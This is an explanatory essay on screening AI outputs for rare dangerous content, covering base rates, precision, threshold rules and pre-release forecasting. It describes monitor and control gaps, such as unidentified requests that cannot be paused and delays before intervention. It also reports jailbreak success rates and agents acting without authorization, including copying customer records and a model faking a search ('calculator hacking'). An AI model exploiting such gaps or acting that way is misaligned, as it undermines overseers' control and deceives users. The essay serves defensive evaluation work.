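# Score thresholds and mandatory escalation in screening for rare dangerous AI outputs

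## What a screen for rare dangerous outputs does

AI companies screen what their deployed systems write and do because a very small share of it could contribute to grave harm. A screen is the whole procedure for deciding which outputs or actions to block, review or let through. Each item it judges may be one exchange (a user's message and the model's reply), one action by an AI agent, an agent's whole run on a task, or an account. Usually a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, gives each item a score, with higher scores for items more likely to be dangerous. The screen flags every item that scores at or above a chosen threshold. A flag may lead to a block, a second automated check or review by a person.

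Help with weapons is the standard example of a rare dangerous output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the most capable model the company had broadly released, describes biological scenarios ranging from a novice pursuing a known pathogen to an expert pursuing a new one. Its cyber scenarios include a self-spreading attack on widely deployed software and the disruption of industrial control systems. Text that involves planned violence, by contrast, may contain no technical help. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that a single message may seem harmless even when the pattern across a long conversation, or several conversations, does not.

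An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line, can also do damage without a malicious user. It may transfer sensitive data without authorization or delete files nobody asked it to touch. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats malicious users and the model's own unauthorized actions as separate routes to severe cyber harm.

How rare these outputs are depends on the severity threshold. OpenAI simulated the use of GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the Astra family, on 50,319 internal coding tasks and labelled the results for misbehaviour. Flags at severity 1 or 2 appeared in 14.80% of tasks. There were 42 flags (0.083%) at severity 3 or above, and none at severity 4.

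### Why a model's own refusals are not enough

The simplest reason to add a separate screen is that people get around the refusals developers train into their models. They do this with jailbreaks, which are prompts built to defeat a model's safety training. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded model, and 4.4% of the time once the company's first generation of separate classifiers was in place.

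Refusal training has improved a good deal. Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacker models generated those prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so neither figure describes ordinary traffic. But Astra still fails to refuse about one in twelve of these requests, so refusals do little to stop someone who can keep trying.

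Intent is a harder problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) called refusal training brittle when users obscure what they want, and poorly suited to dual-use subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer may be safe and a detailed one dangerous. OpenAI responded by training its models on the safety of the answer instead of a yes-or-no reading of the request. That helps, but requests can still be ambiguous. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of misuse detection, points out that harmful cyber prompts closely resemble common and valuable defensive ones. A user can also split a harmful project into steps that are each permissible and spread them over several sessions or accounts, so that no single reply is the obvious one to refuse.

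Refusal also works only when there is a request to refuse. When an agent oversteps its permissions unprompted, a check outside the model has to detect it.

A screen adds little if it fails on the same items as the model. For this reason, OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers, hoping that a disguise that gets past one will not get past the other. Some attacks may still get past both. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their own techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the defence.

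### One exchange, from first score to ban

Suppose a user asks Astra, under some pretext, to improve a method for modifying a toxin, and the model begins to answer. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI runs probes, which are small classifiers that run on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes to produce each word). If the probes detect signs that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text to the user while a separate check examines it. If that check confirms the harm, generation stops, and otherwise the text resumes.

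A two-tier monitor also covers every conversation. The first tier is a fast classifier that checks only whether the content concerns biological and chemical risks or cybersecurity. If it does, the content goes to a slower "safety reasoner", a language model that places the response in a written taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk part. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that the classifier runs first because OpenAI's reasoner takes too much time and computation to run on everything.

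The user sees a delay, followed by either the rest of the answer or a notice. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says such a notice does not by itself mean the company has found a violation.

Human review comes after these automated steps and, for weapons-related content, happens mostly at the account level. An account that reaches a defined risk threshold may go to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to manual review. Depending on the findings, OpenAI may add monitoring, apply stricter blocking, restrict the account's access to biological or cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban it. Bans are the exception, and for problematic content in general, OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes a warning or a block as the typical response.

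Human reviewers get involved sooner when the concern is planned violence. After an automated flag, trained reviewers read the exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. They may dismiss the flag, pass the case up for more detailed review, or find a violation that calls for a ban. A limited number of cases go on to an in-depth investigation with structured criteria. If OpenAI finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, it notifies law enforcement.

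### One agent action, from first score to pause

Suppose an agent assigned to tidy a code repository starts copying customer records to an outside server. For Astra, OpenAI monitors the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting), its actions, and the conversation's inputs and outputs. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes this monitoring as an additional layer behind the primary safeguard, the model's own alignment.

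The monitor runs alongside the agent and does not hold up each step for approval. If it finds a potentially high-severity problem, it can pause or end the conversation. In some products the user can then read an explanation, review what the agent did and decide whether to resume. Conversations that the monitor stops through the programming interface may be impossible to restart. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor may miss misaligned behaviour and that harm can occur before it intervenes. Coverage is also incomplete because some requests reach the model without a persistent identifier. The monitor can still raise an alert on one of these requests, but it cannot join them into a complete run or pause the conversation automatically.

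The procedure is stricter for training and testing inside the company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that run at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass concerns to a series of increasingly powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. A likely violation of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the flag is false. Stopping when in doubt is right for an agent with dangerous capabilities, but the two steps can take an hour in total, and an agent can do a great deal in that time. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors.

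### The four outcomes of a yes-or-no test

Each decision to flag an item or not has four possible outcomes, however many stages the screen has. The counts below come from an invented test in which a classifier judges 1,000 dangerous and 1,000 harmless items.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | 900 (true positives) | 100 (false negatives, or misses) | 1,000 |
| **Harmless** | 1 (false positive) | 999 (true negatives) | 1,000 |

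Three measures summarize the table:

- Recall is the share of dangerous items that the classifier flags: 900 / 1,000, or 90%. It equals one minus the false negative rate.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags: 1 / 1,000, or 0.1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly dangerous: 900 / 901, or about 99.9%.

Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated from a single row, so they stay the same if the number of items in the other row changes. Precision is calculated from both rows. It is very high here because half of the test items are dangerous, and it falls steeply when dangerous items are rare.

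The rows also depend on knowing which items are dangerous. OpenAI had biology and cybersecurity experts, along with its own employees, validate the test examples for its misuse monitor. The examples were deliberately difficult, mixing borderline cases from real traffic, conversations from OpenAI's investigators and synthetic text. Recall on them may differ from recall on ordinary requests.

### Blocking before delivery and flagging afterwards

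Blocking an output before delivery can prevent the harm, but the screen has to work within seconds, and its false positives immediately affect people who did nothing wrong. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no evident connection to cybersecurity. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, a screen that blocks outright needs a very low false positive rate.

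It is sometimes acceptable for a screen to miss a dangerous output. OpenAI's working hypothesis on biological weapons is that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so one response that gets past one layer of safeguards matters less than a steady supply of them. Extending that reasoning to a finished software exploit would be unwise, because an attacker may be able to use the exploit as soon as they receive it.

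If a first flag triggers a second check, so that the user faces a short wait instead of a refusal, the first classifier can flag far more harmless items. Anthropic makes this point about its own two-stage design.

Flagging an output after delivery doesn't interrupt the user's work. A false positive takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time and some of the user's privacy, so this kind of screen can tolerate more false positives, up to the review budget (the number of items that people can examine properly in a given time). Reviewers can also read the whole conversation, which isn't yet complete when a check runs on a half-finished answer. But even a correct flag comes after delivery, and there may be no later check to catch what this one misses. The delay can be acceptable for planned violence, because days or weeks may pass between the conversation and the act, but it is plainly unacceptable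 for an agent that is deleting a database.

Faster monitoring can shift the line between reviewing an action afterward and checking it beforehand. The trade publication SecurityBrief reported that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed interactions within 30 minutes of their completion, and that a shorter delay could eventually allow checks before an action.

### A score threshold or a mandatory sign

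A screen can decide in two ways that an item needs attention. The usual way is the threshold. Kramár and colleagues write the rule for a probe as

flag = 1 if σ(f(X) + b) > τ, and 0 otherwise.

X is the model's activations on the text, f is the probe, b is a constant learned along with the probe, and σ is a function that maps the result to a score between 0 and 1. Lowering the threshold, τ, catches more dangerous items but also flags more harmless ones.

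The other way is a mandatory sign, a warning sign listed in advance by the designers that sends an item to review whatever its score. OpenAI's rule of paging three teams about a likely breach of a critical security boundary comes close to this, although an automated system still has to judge what is likely. Matching an uploaded file against a list of known harmful files would be a purer case, because the system wouldn't have to judge likelihood.

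A designer might well want both a score threshold and a list of signs that trigger mandatory escalation. A score can pick up combinations that nobody thought to list, and it lets the company adjust the volume of flags to what its reviewers can handle. But it reduces everything about an item to one number, which may stay below the threshold when an otherwise ordinary conversation contains a single grave detail. A mandatory sign guarantees that someone reviews such a detail. It also gives auditors a rule they can later use to check what the staff did. But a list covers only the dangers foreseen by the people who wrote it, and every sign on it adds false positives that use up the review budget.

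### The running example

The numbers below are invented and don't describe any real company. They stay the same throughout so that the effect of each design choice is easy to follow.

- The system handles 10 million exchanges a day.
- One exchange in 100,000 is truly dangerous, which makes 100 a day.
- The first classifier has a recall of 90%.
- Its false positive rate is 0.1%.

Published figures offer only a rough check on the base rate, the share of all items that are truly dangerous. According to the news report *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents*, the company's internal monitor reviewed tens of millions of coding runs in about five months, and roughly 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate internal tests. That is roughly one in tens of thousands, but it counts alerts, which may not be real dangers, and covers only employees' use.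 One in 100,000 is therefore a plausible order of magnitude to reason with, but not an estimate.

The example also simplifies by treating danger as yes-or-no, although companies grade severity, and by assuming the classifier has the same recall on clumsy requests as on skilled jailbreaks. It also assumes the company knows how many dangerous exchanges it receives, which no real company does.

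## Base rates and what a flag is worth

In the running example, the 100 dangerous exchanges a day produce 90 flags and 10 misses. The other 9,999,900 exchanges are harmless, but a false positive rate of 0.1% adds about 10,000 flags. Precision is therefore 90 / 10,090, or about 0.9%, which means about one in every 112 flagged exchanges is dangerous.

The same classifier had a precision of 99.9% in the balanced test. Here harmless items outnumber dangerous ones by almost 100,000 to one.

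### Bayes' rule, in probabilities and in odds

Bayes' rule gives the same result for any set of numbers. If D means that an item is dangerous and F means that the screen flags it, then

P(D | F) = P(D) × P(F | D) / [P(D) × P(F | D) + P(not D) × P(F | not D)]

The left side is precision. On the right, P(D) is the base rate, P(F | D) is recall and P(F | not D) is the false positive rate. Multiplying the top and bottom by 10 million items gives the earlier counts, with 90 on top and 90 plus about 10,000 below.

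The rule is easier to use in odds, meaning the chance that an item is dangerous divided by the chance that it is harmless:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (recall / false positive rate)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a dangerous item is to be flagged than a harmless one. Here it is 0.9 / 0.001, or 900. The odds that an item is dangerous are 1 to 99,999 before the flag, so they are 900 to 99,999, or about 1 to 111, after it.

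A flag from this classifier is strong evidence because it multiplies the odds that an exchange is dangerous by 900, but those odds start very low. The absence of a flag is also evidence, though weaker. About one in a million unflagged exchanges is dangerous, compared with one in 100,000 exchanges overall.

With the likelihood ratio fixed at 900, precision depends entirely on the base rate:

| Base rate | Precision | False flags for each true one |
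|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% | 0.001 |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 1.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.3% | 11 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 111 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.09% | 1,111 |

Raising recall barely improves precision. A classifier that caught all 100 dangerous exchanges at the same false positive rate would have a precision of 1.0% instead of 0.9%. For half of the flags to be real, the likelihood ratio would have to be 99,999. At 90% recall, that means a false positive rate of about 0.0009%, or 90 false flags a day, which is 111 times lower than the 0.1% in the example. As a rule of thumb, 50% precision on rare items requires a false positive rate equal to the base rate multiplied by recall.

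A false-positive rate as low as 0.0009% is difficult even to verify. A tester who saw no false flags in 300,000 harmless exchanges still couldn't quite rule out a higher true rate at 95% confidence. A company may also not need 50% of its flags to be correct. If the next step is an automated check that costs a fraction of a cent, 0.9% may be good enough.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

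Computer security researchers faced this problem long before AI companies did. Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* describes a hypothetical small installation with about two dozen users and about a million log records a day. It assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, and one security officer who probably has other duties. Twenty of the million daily records therefore show signs of intrusion, a base rate of 2 in 100,000, which is twice that of the running example.

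Under these assumptions, a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are real, so a 30-point drop in recall lowers precision by only about 8 points. The false alarm rate matters far more. At 1 in 1,000, counting ten records as one event, the officer gets about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Precision is then around 2%, and Axelsson expected that nobody would still care when the alarm went off.

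He then compared this requirement with published tests. Detectors that look for unusual behaviour had false alarm rates several orders of magnitude too high. Some detectors that match known attack patterns came close to meeting the requirement, but their detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to them. He also suspected that the tests understated false alarm rates, because the testers had varied the attacks but kept the background traffic much the same.

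The argument has limits, most of which Axelsson stated himself. His probabilities were subjective guesses. He chose ten records as the unit partly for convenience, and an intruder using a stolen account might leave many more traces. He had no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, so he borrowed from studies of operators in power stations and paper mills. He also stressed that nobody had shown that intrusion detection cannot work. The algebra holds whatever the inputs, so a designer has to judge a false alarm rate against the number of real events expected, and even 0.1% can be too high when those events are rare.

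A low-precision alarm can still be useful if the response to it is proportionate. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is costly, and ignoring the signals, which makes the detector pointless.

### Why accuracy and ROC area look good on a useless screen

Accuracy is the share of all items that a classifier gets right. The classifier in the running example has an accuracy of 99.9%. A program that never flags anything gets 9,999,900 of 10 million exchanges right, an accuracy of 99.999%, so it scores higher than the classifier even though it catches no dangerous exchanges.

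Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on dangerous items and accuracy on harmless items, avoids that problem but still gives the example classifier about 95%. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software that looks for early abnormal growths in the oesophagus, warns that balanced accuracy can overstate a system's clinical usefulness, because even a low false positive rate may produce a prohibitive number of false alarms.

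The most common measure in research papers is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it does not depend on the base rate. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect ranking.

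The area gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, but a screen for rare events can use only the very lowest rates. Suppose every dangerous exchange scores higher than 99% of harmless exchanges and lower than the remaining 1%. The AUROC is 0.99, which looks excellent. But to catch even one dangerous exchange, the company has to set the threshold low enough to flag 1% of harmless traffic, or about 100,000 exchanges a day.

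Real detectors show a milder version of the same thing. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors of agents that an attacker had taken over. One had an AUROC of 0.879. With its threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, and with attacks making up 2% of the data, its precision was 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. These figures imply that an alert multiplies the odds of an attack by only about four, so precision would be 0.4% at an attack rate of 0.1%. A second detector had a higher AUROC of 0.936 and reached 23.8% precision at the 2% rate, but it caught only 68% of attacks instead of the intended 80%.

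That work also found that the mix of harmless items mattered as much as the rarity of attacks. The false positive rate therefore depends partly on the traffic, though the arithmetic above treats it as a fixed property of the classifier. A misuse classifier tested on recipes and homework will have a higher false positive rate once security engineers start using the product.

Monitors that read a model's internal activations have the same problem. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports AUROCs of about 0.96 and 0.93 for agent monitors in two settings. Neither monitor met the study's requirement of at least 80% recall at both a 5% and a 10% false positive rate. At 5%, their recall was 64% and 72%. They did beat monitors without access to the activations, but a 5% false positive rate in the running example would still mean half a million false flags a day.

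Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, attribute the confusion to an intuitive but wrong interpretation of specificity, the share of harmless items that a classifier leaves unflagged. A specificity of 99.9%, for example, sounds like near-certainty. They recommend plotting precision against recall, which shows how false positives lower the share of flags that are correct. Summarising that plot by the area under its curve does not solve the problem, however. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common belief that this area is generally a better measure than the area under the ROC curve when one class is rare, and show that it can unduly favour improvements in groups where positives are more frequent.

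It is more useful to report the classifier's recall at a stated low false positive rate and its precision at the base rate expected in deployment, preferably with the number of flags per day. Testers can't measure that precision directly on a test set that is half dangerous, but they can calculate it with Bayes' rule. The choice of measure can change which system looks better. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), which studied detectors for safety violations and hallucinations, found that letting a detector reason before answering improved its accuracy but could reduce its recall at the low false positive rates that matter in deployment.

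Recall at a single false positive rate is noisy because it may depend on a few harmless items that happened to score high. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) therefore uses a version of AUROC with a logarithmic false positive axis, covering only rates from 0.1% to 10%. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) uses the same range and credits the measure to Anthropic. This is a clear improvement on ordinary AUROC, but the running example's false positive rate of 0.1% is the lowest the measure covers, and the 0.0009% needed for 50% precision is about 100 times lower.

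### Published rates in deployed systems

Calculating precision at the deployed base rate requires knowing that rate, and companies have published few figures. The best known come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company wrote detailed guides defining each kind of sensitive conversation, reviewed the definitions with outside experts and applied them to production traffic. It estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted these shares into about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users.

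Newer figures cover failures by the model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, sampled about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 from two weeks in March 2026. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation against a written description of each kind of misbehaviour.

| What the company counted | Unit | Rate per 100,000 | Source |
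|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Weekly users | 70 | OpenAI |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Messages | 10 | OpenAI |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | Weekly users | 150 | OpenAI |
| Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | Messages | 50 | OpenAI |
| Compliance with requests about violent wrongdoing | Model replies | 15.9 | Williams and colleagues |
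| Praise of or help for extremist causes | Model replies | 4.6 | Williams and colleagues |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | Model replies | 3.7 | Williams and colleagues |

The rate for psychosis or mania is seven times higher per user than per message, since one person sends many messages in a week. The earlier figures describe users in crisis, to whom the model may respond well, rather than dangerous outputs. The later figures are closer to what a screen looks for, but their categories are broad, and helping with some kind of violent crime is usually far less serious than helping with a biological weapon. If broad categories occur at 4 to 16 per 100,000, the running example's rate of 1 per 100,000 is probably too high for the gravest harms.

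Base rates also change between models. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the measured rate for extremism rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000, while violent wrongdoing fell from 24.9 to 15.9. When events are this rare, precision is almost proportional to the base rate, so a new model can change a screen's precision several-fold even if the screen stays the same. Some of the movement may be noise, because the smallest rates are based on few cases. The sample also excludes OpenAI's business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

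### How a screen's errors distort the base rate

All these figures come from automated classifiers or graders, which make the same kinds of error as the screen. The share of items that a classifier flags is

flagged share = recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

In the running example, 0.101% of exchanges are flagged, about a hundred times the true base rate of 0.001%. A company that knew the recall and false positive rate exactly could solve the equation for the base rate. But a small error in the false positive rate causes a large error in the result. If the company believed the false positive rate was 0.09% when it was really 0.1%, it would calculate a base rate of 12 in 100,000, twelve times too high. If it believed the rate was 0.11%, it would calculate a negative base rate.

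The published rates are open to the same doubt. If the grader in the GPT-5.4 study wrongly marked one harmless reply in 10,000 as helping with violent wrongdoing, false positives would make up about 10 of the 15.9 cases per 100,000. The false positive rate can't be much higher than that, because false positives alone would then exceed the total. But even a rate that low leaves open whether most of the flagged replies are true positives. Williams and colleagues had validated their graders and describe the rates as outputs of a fixed measuring procedure that may be imperfect. OpenAI also acknowledged in 2025 that small differences in method can significantly change the reported numbers and that useful recall requires tolerating some false positives.

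Misses, by contrast, make the estimate too low. If reviewers checked every flag in the running example and counted only the confirmed ones, they would find 90 of the 100 dangerous exchanges a day. The error is modest only because the example assumes 90% recall. A real company can't learn its recall from flagged items alone and has to sample what the screen let through. Recall is likely to be lowest where the behaviour is deceptive, since graders often depend on the model's written reasoning to see what it was doing.

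### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Before release there is no traffic to measure, and ordinary tests are far too small to catch such rare outputs reliably. A random sample of 1,000 exchanges from the running example has only about a 1% chance of containing a dangerous one. In deployment, though, if a million queries a day each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, the company should expect one a day on average.

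In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Anthropic researchers Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a way to extrapolate from small tests to larger numbers of queries. They replace the yes-or-no result of a test with an elicitation probability, the chance that any one attempt at a given query produces the behaviour. A query that never produces the behaviour in a small test may still have a probability of one in 10,000. The researchers measure this probability for each test query and study how the highest values grow as the number of queries increases.

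The extrapolation relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. It converts each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). If n is the number of queries among which one is expected to score at least ψ, then for large n the relationship is approximately a straight line:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to the size of the deployment. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. Under the formula, −log p shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries. The forecast for the worst query in 100,000 is then about 1 in 60, so a behaviour that almost never appears in the test would turn up routinely for somebody in deployment.

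To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them and checked those forecasts against up to 90,000 others. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries. This difference matters because underestimates are the dangerous errors. But a factor of ten is a wide margin for planning a review budget, since it could mean 100 dangerous exchanges a day or 1,000.

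The line's predictions could be wrong for several reasons. The line depends on ten data points, and the test may be too small to have reached the part of the distribution where the straight-line rule holds. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but leaves out every other way of saying the same thing. The largest extrapolation was three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to the running example's 10 million exchanges would take four. The most serious weakness is the assumption that deployment queries resemble test queries, because attackers change their wording when an attempt fails and the study did not model that.

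The wording of a question can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model rephrase harmful questions without trying to disguise them. For Microsoft's Phi-4, one question about spreading xenophobia had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, while a paraphrase of it had a 19% chance. A forecast based on a single version of each question could therefore be off by several orders of magnitude.

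The same study also measures elicitation probabilities without picking a target sentence in advance. It alters the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, samples from the altered model, and reweights each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. But an automated judge still decides which answers are harmful, and it can produce false positives. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 harmful questions 10,000 times, and 74% of the questions got at least one answer judged harmful. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers would produce a hit on 63% of questions even if the model never misbehaved. The judge's false positive rate was probably lower than that, since another model had hits on only 18% of questions, but with this many samples it needs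 as much scrutiny as the model's rate of harmful answers.

OpenAI's method uses real conversations rather than artificial queries. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write it. Graders then counted the misbehaviour. The forecasts generally came within a factor of two to five of the rates later measured in production, although for GPT-5.4 they were no better on average than assuming nothing would change from the previous model. They did better for the behaviours whose rates changed most. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that gap came from differences between the simulated and real environments.

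Sample size also limits this approach. The study assumed that its audit would reliably detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, which with 700,000 conversations meant a rate of about 3 in 100,000. At the running example's base rate, the sample would contain seven cases on average, and the audit could miss them. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would most likely not appear in the sample.

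## Setting the score threshold

Whoever sets a threshold needs a reason to stop at one score rather than another. Three rules supply such a reason.

| Rule | What fixes the threshold | What the company has to know | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | The cost of a false positive relative to the cost of a miss | Both costs, and the probability that an item is dangerous | Deciding whether a check is worth its price |
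| Neyman–Pearson | A limit on the false positive rate | The scores of many harmless items | Automatic blocking |
| Budget | The number of items people can examine | The volume of traffic and the spread of its scores | Human review |

Each rule sets a cut-off on the same scores, so for a given classifier and stream of traffic, choosing the cut-off by one rule also fixes the other quantities. In the running example, a false positive rate of 0.1% also means about 10,090 flags a day.

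### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that an item is dangerous, C_FN the cost of missing a dangerous item and C_FP the cost of flagging a harmless one. Letting the item through has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Flagging is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

and solving for p gives

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false positive, it is 1%. Elkan (2001) states the general principle in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, that the best decision is the one with the lowest expected loss. It can therefore be right to treat an item as dangerous when it is probably harmless, just as a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

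In Elkan's example, the cut-off depends on the size of the payment. He supposes that refusing a legitimate customer costs the bank $20 in annoyance, while approving a fraud costs it the whole amount. With his other figures, the cut-off is about 15% for a $100 payment and 4% for a $1,000 payment. By the same logic, a screen for dangers that differ greatly in severity should have a separate threshold for each.

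Now suppose that in the running example a review costs $5 and a miss costs $5 million. The cut-off is 5 / 5,000,005, or about one in a million. The base rate is ten times higher, so an exchange qualifies for review even before the classifier scores it. Exchanges that the classifier doesn't flag also qualify, but only just. Reviewing all 9,989,910 of them would cost $49.95 million a day and prevent ten misses that would cost $50 million in total.

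If the company followed the rule, it would review nearly everything. A finely graded score might let it skip some exchanges whose probability of being dangerous is well below one in a million, but checking that probability would take millions of labelled examples. Nobody can staff 10 million reviews a day, or even 1% of that, so the company ends up setting the threshold according to its review budget.

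The formula assumes that correct decisions cost nothing, but the company also spends $5 on reviewing a dangerous exchange. Elkan warns that such inconsistencies are easy to make and can distort decisions, but here the correction only moves the cut-off from 5 / 5,000,005 to 5 / 5,000,000.

Blocking needs a higher threshold than review because its false positives do more harm. Someone whose legitimate request is blocked may lose hours of work, and the company may lose the customer. If a wrongful block costs $500 instead of $5, the cut-off rises a hundredfold, to about one in 10,000. Even that is probably too low, because pricing each exchange separately ignores the risk that frequent blocks will make people stop relying on the product.

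### Fixing the false positive rate

Under the Neyman–Pearson rule, the company sets a limit on the false positive rate and maximizes recall within it. With a single score, the company lowers the threshold until the false positive rate reaches the limit. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) contrast this rule with ordinary classification, which minimizes the total number of errors, and with cost-weighted training, which gives no guarantee about either false positives or false negatives.

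The Neyman–Pearson rule suits automatic blocking because the company can promise to interrupt at most one harmless exchange in 1,000. The company doesn't need to estimate the base rate or how much harm a miss would do. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018), a study of text classification, compares this rule with minimizing total errors, using a 5% limit on false positives. When positives are twice as common as negatives, the cut-off that minimizes total errors produces a false positive rate of 25.7%, while the Neyman–Pearson cut-off keeps the rate at 5%. When dangerous items are as rare as one in 100,000, minimizing total errors has the opposite problem of flagging almost nothing.

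The rule's weakness is that it puts no limit on misses, so a classifier with 9% recall can satisfy it as well as one with 90%.

For Google DeepMind's misuse probes, Kramár and colleagues use a compromise. They choose the threshold that minimizes a weighted sum of error rates on validation data, with a weight of 50 for flagging ordinary harmless prompts, 5 for misses, and 2 for flagging harmless prompts that closely resemble attacks. Because the weights apply to rates, the relative weight of a single error depends on how rare dangerous exchanges are. In the running example, one percentage point of recall is one exchange a day, while a tenth of a percentage point on the false positive rate is 10,000 exchanges. One miss therefore counts as much as about 10,000 false positives, even though the weight for false positives is ten times larger. This is the same ratio as between a miss that costs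 $5 million and a wrongful block that costs $500.

### Working to a review budget

If people can examine a share k of all items, the budget rule sets the threshold at the score that only a share k of items exceed. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (Hassanzadeh, Dervovic and colleagues, 2021) derives this as the best fixed threshold when inspectors must examine each item on arrival or not at all. If the threshold is lower, inspectors use up their capacity on weak cases early in the day and miss strong ones that arrive later, while a higher threshold leaves some of their time unused.

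Waiting until the end of the day and picking the highest scores does better than any fixed threshold. In tests on card payments, a threshold that changed with the time and the remaining review capacity did almost as well. A company that reviews exchanges after delivery can wait until the end of the day, provided the danger doesn't require a faster response.

Suppose the company in the running example can review 1,000 exchanges a day. It must then flag only one exchange in 10,000, about a tenth of what the classifier flags at its present threshold. Reviewers will find all 90 dangerous exchanges among the 10,090 current flags if those exchanges rank in the top 1,000, but only about nine if the order is random. Recall measured at a false positive rate of 0.1% is the same in both cases, so the company needs to measure recall at the flag rate its reviewers can handle.

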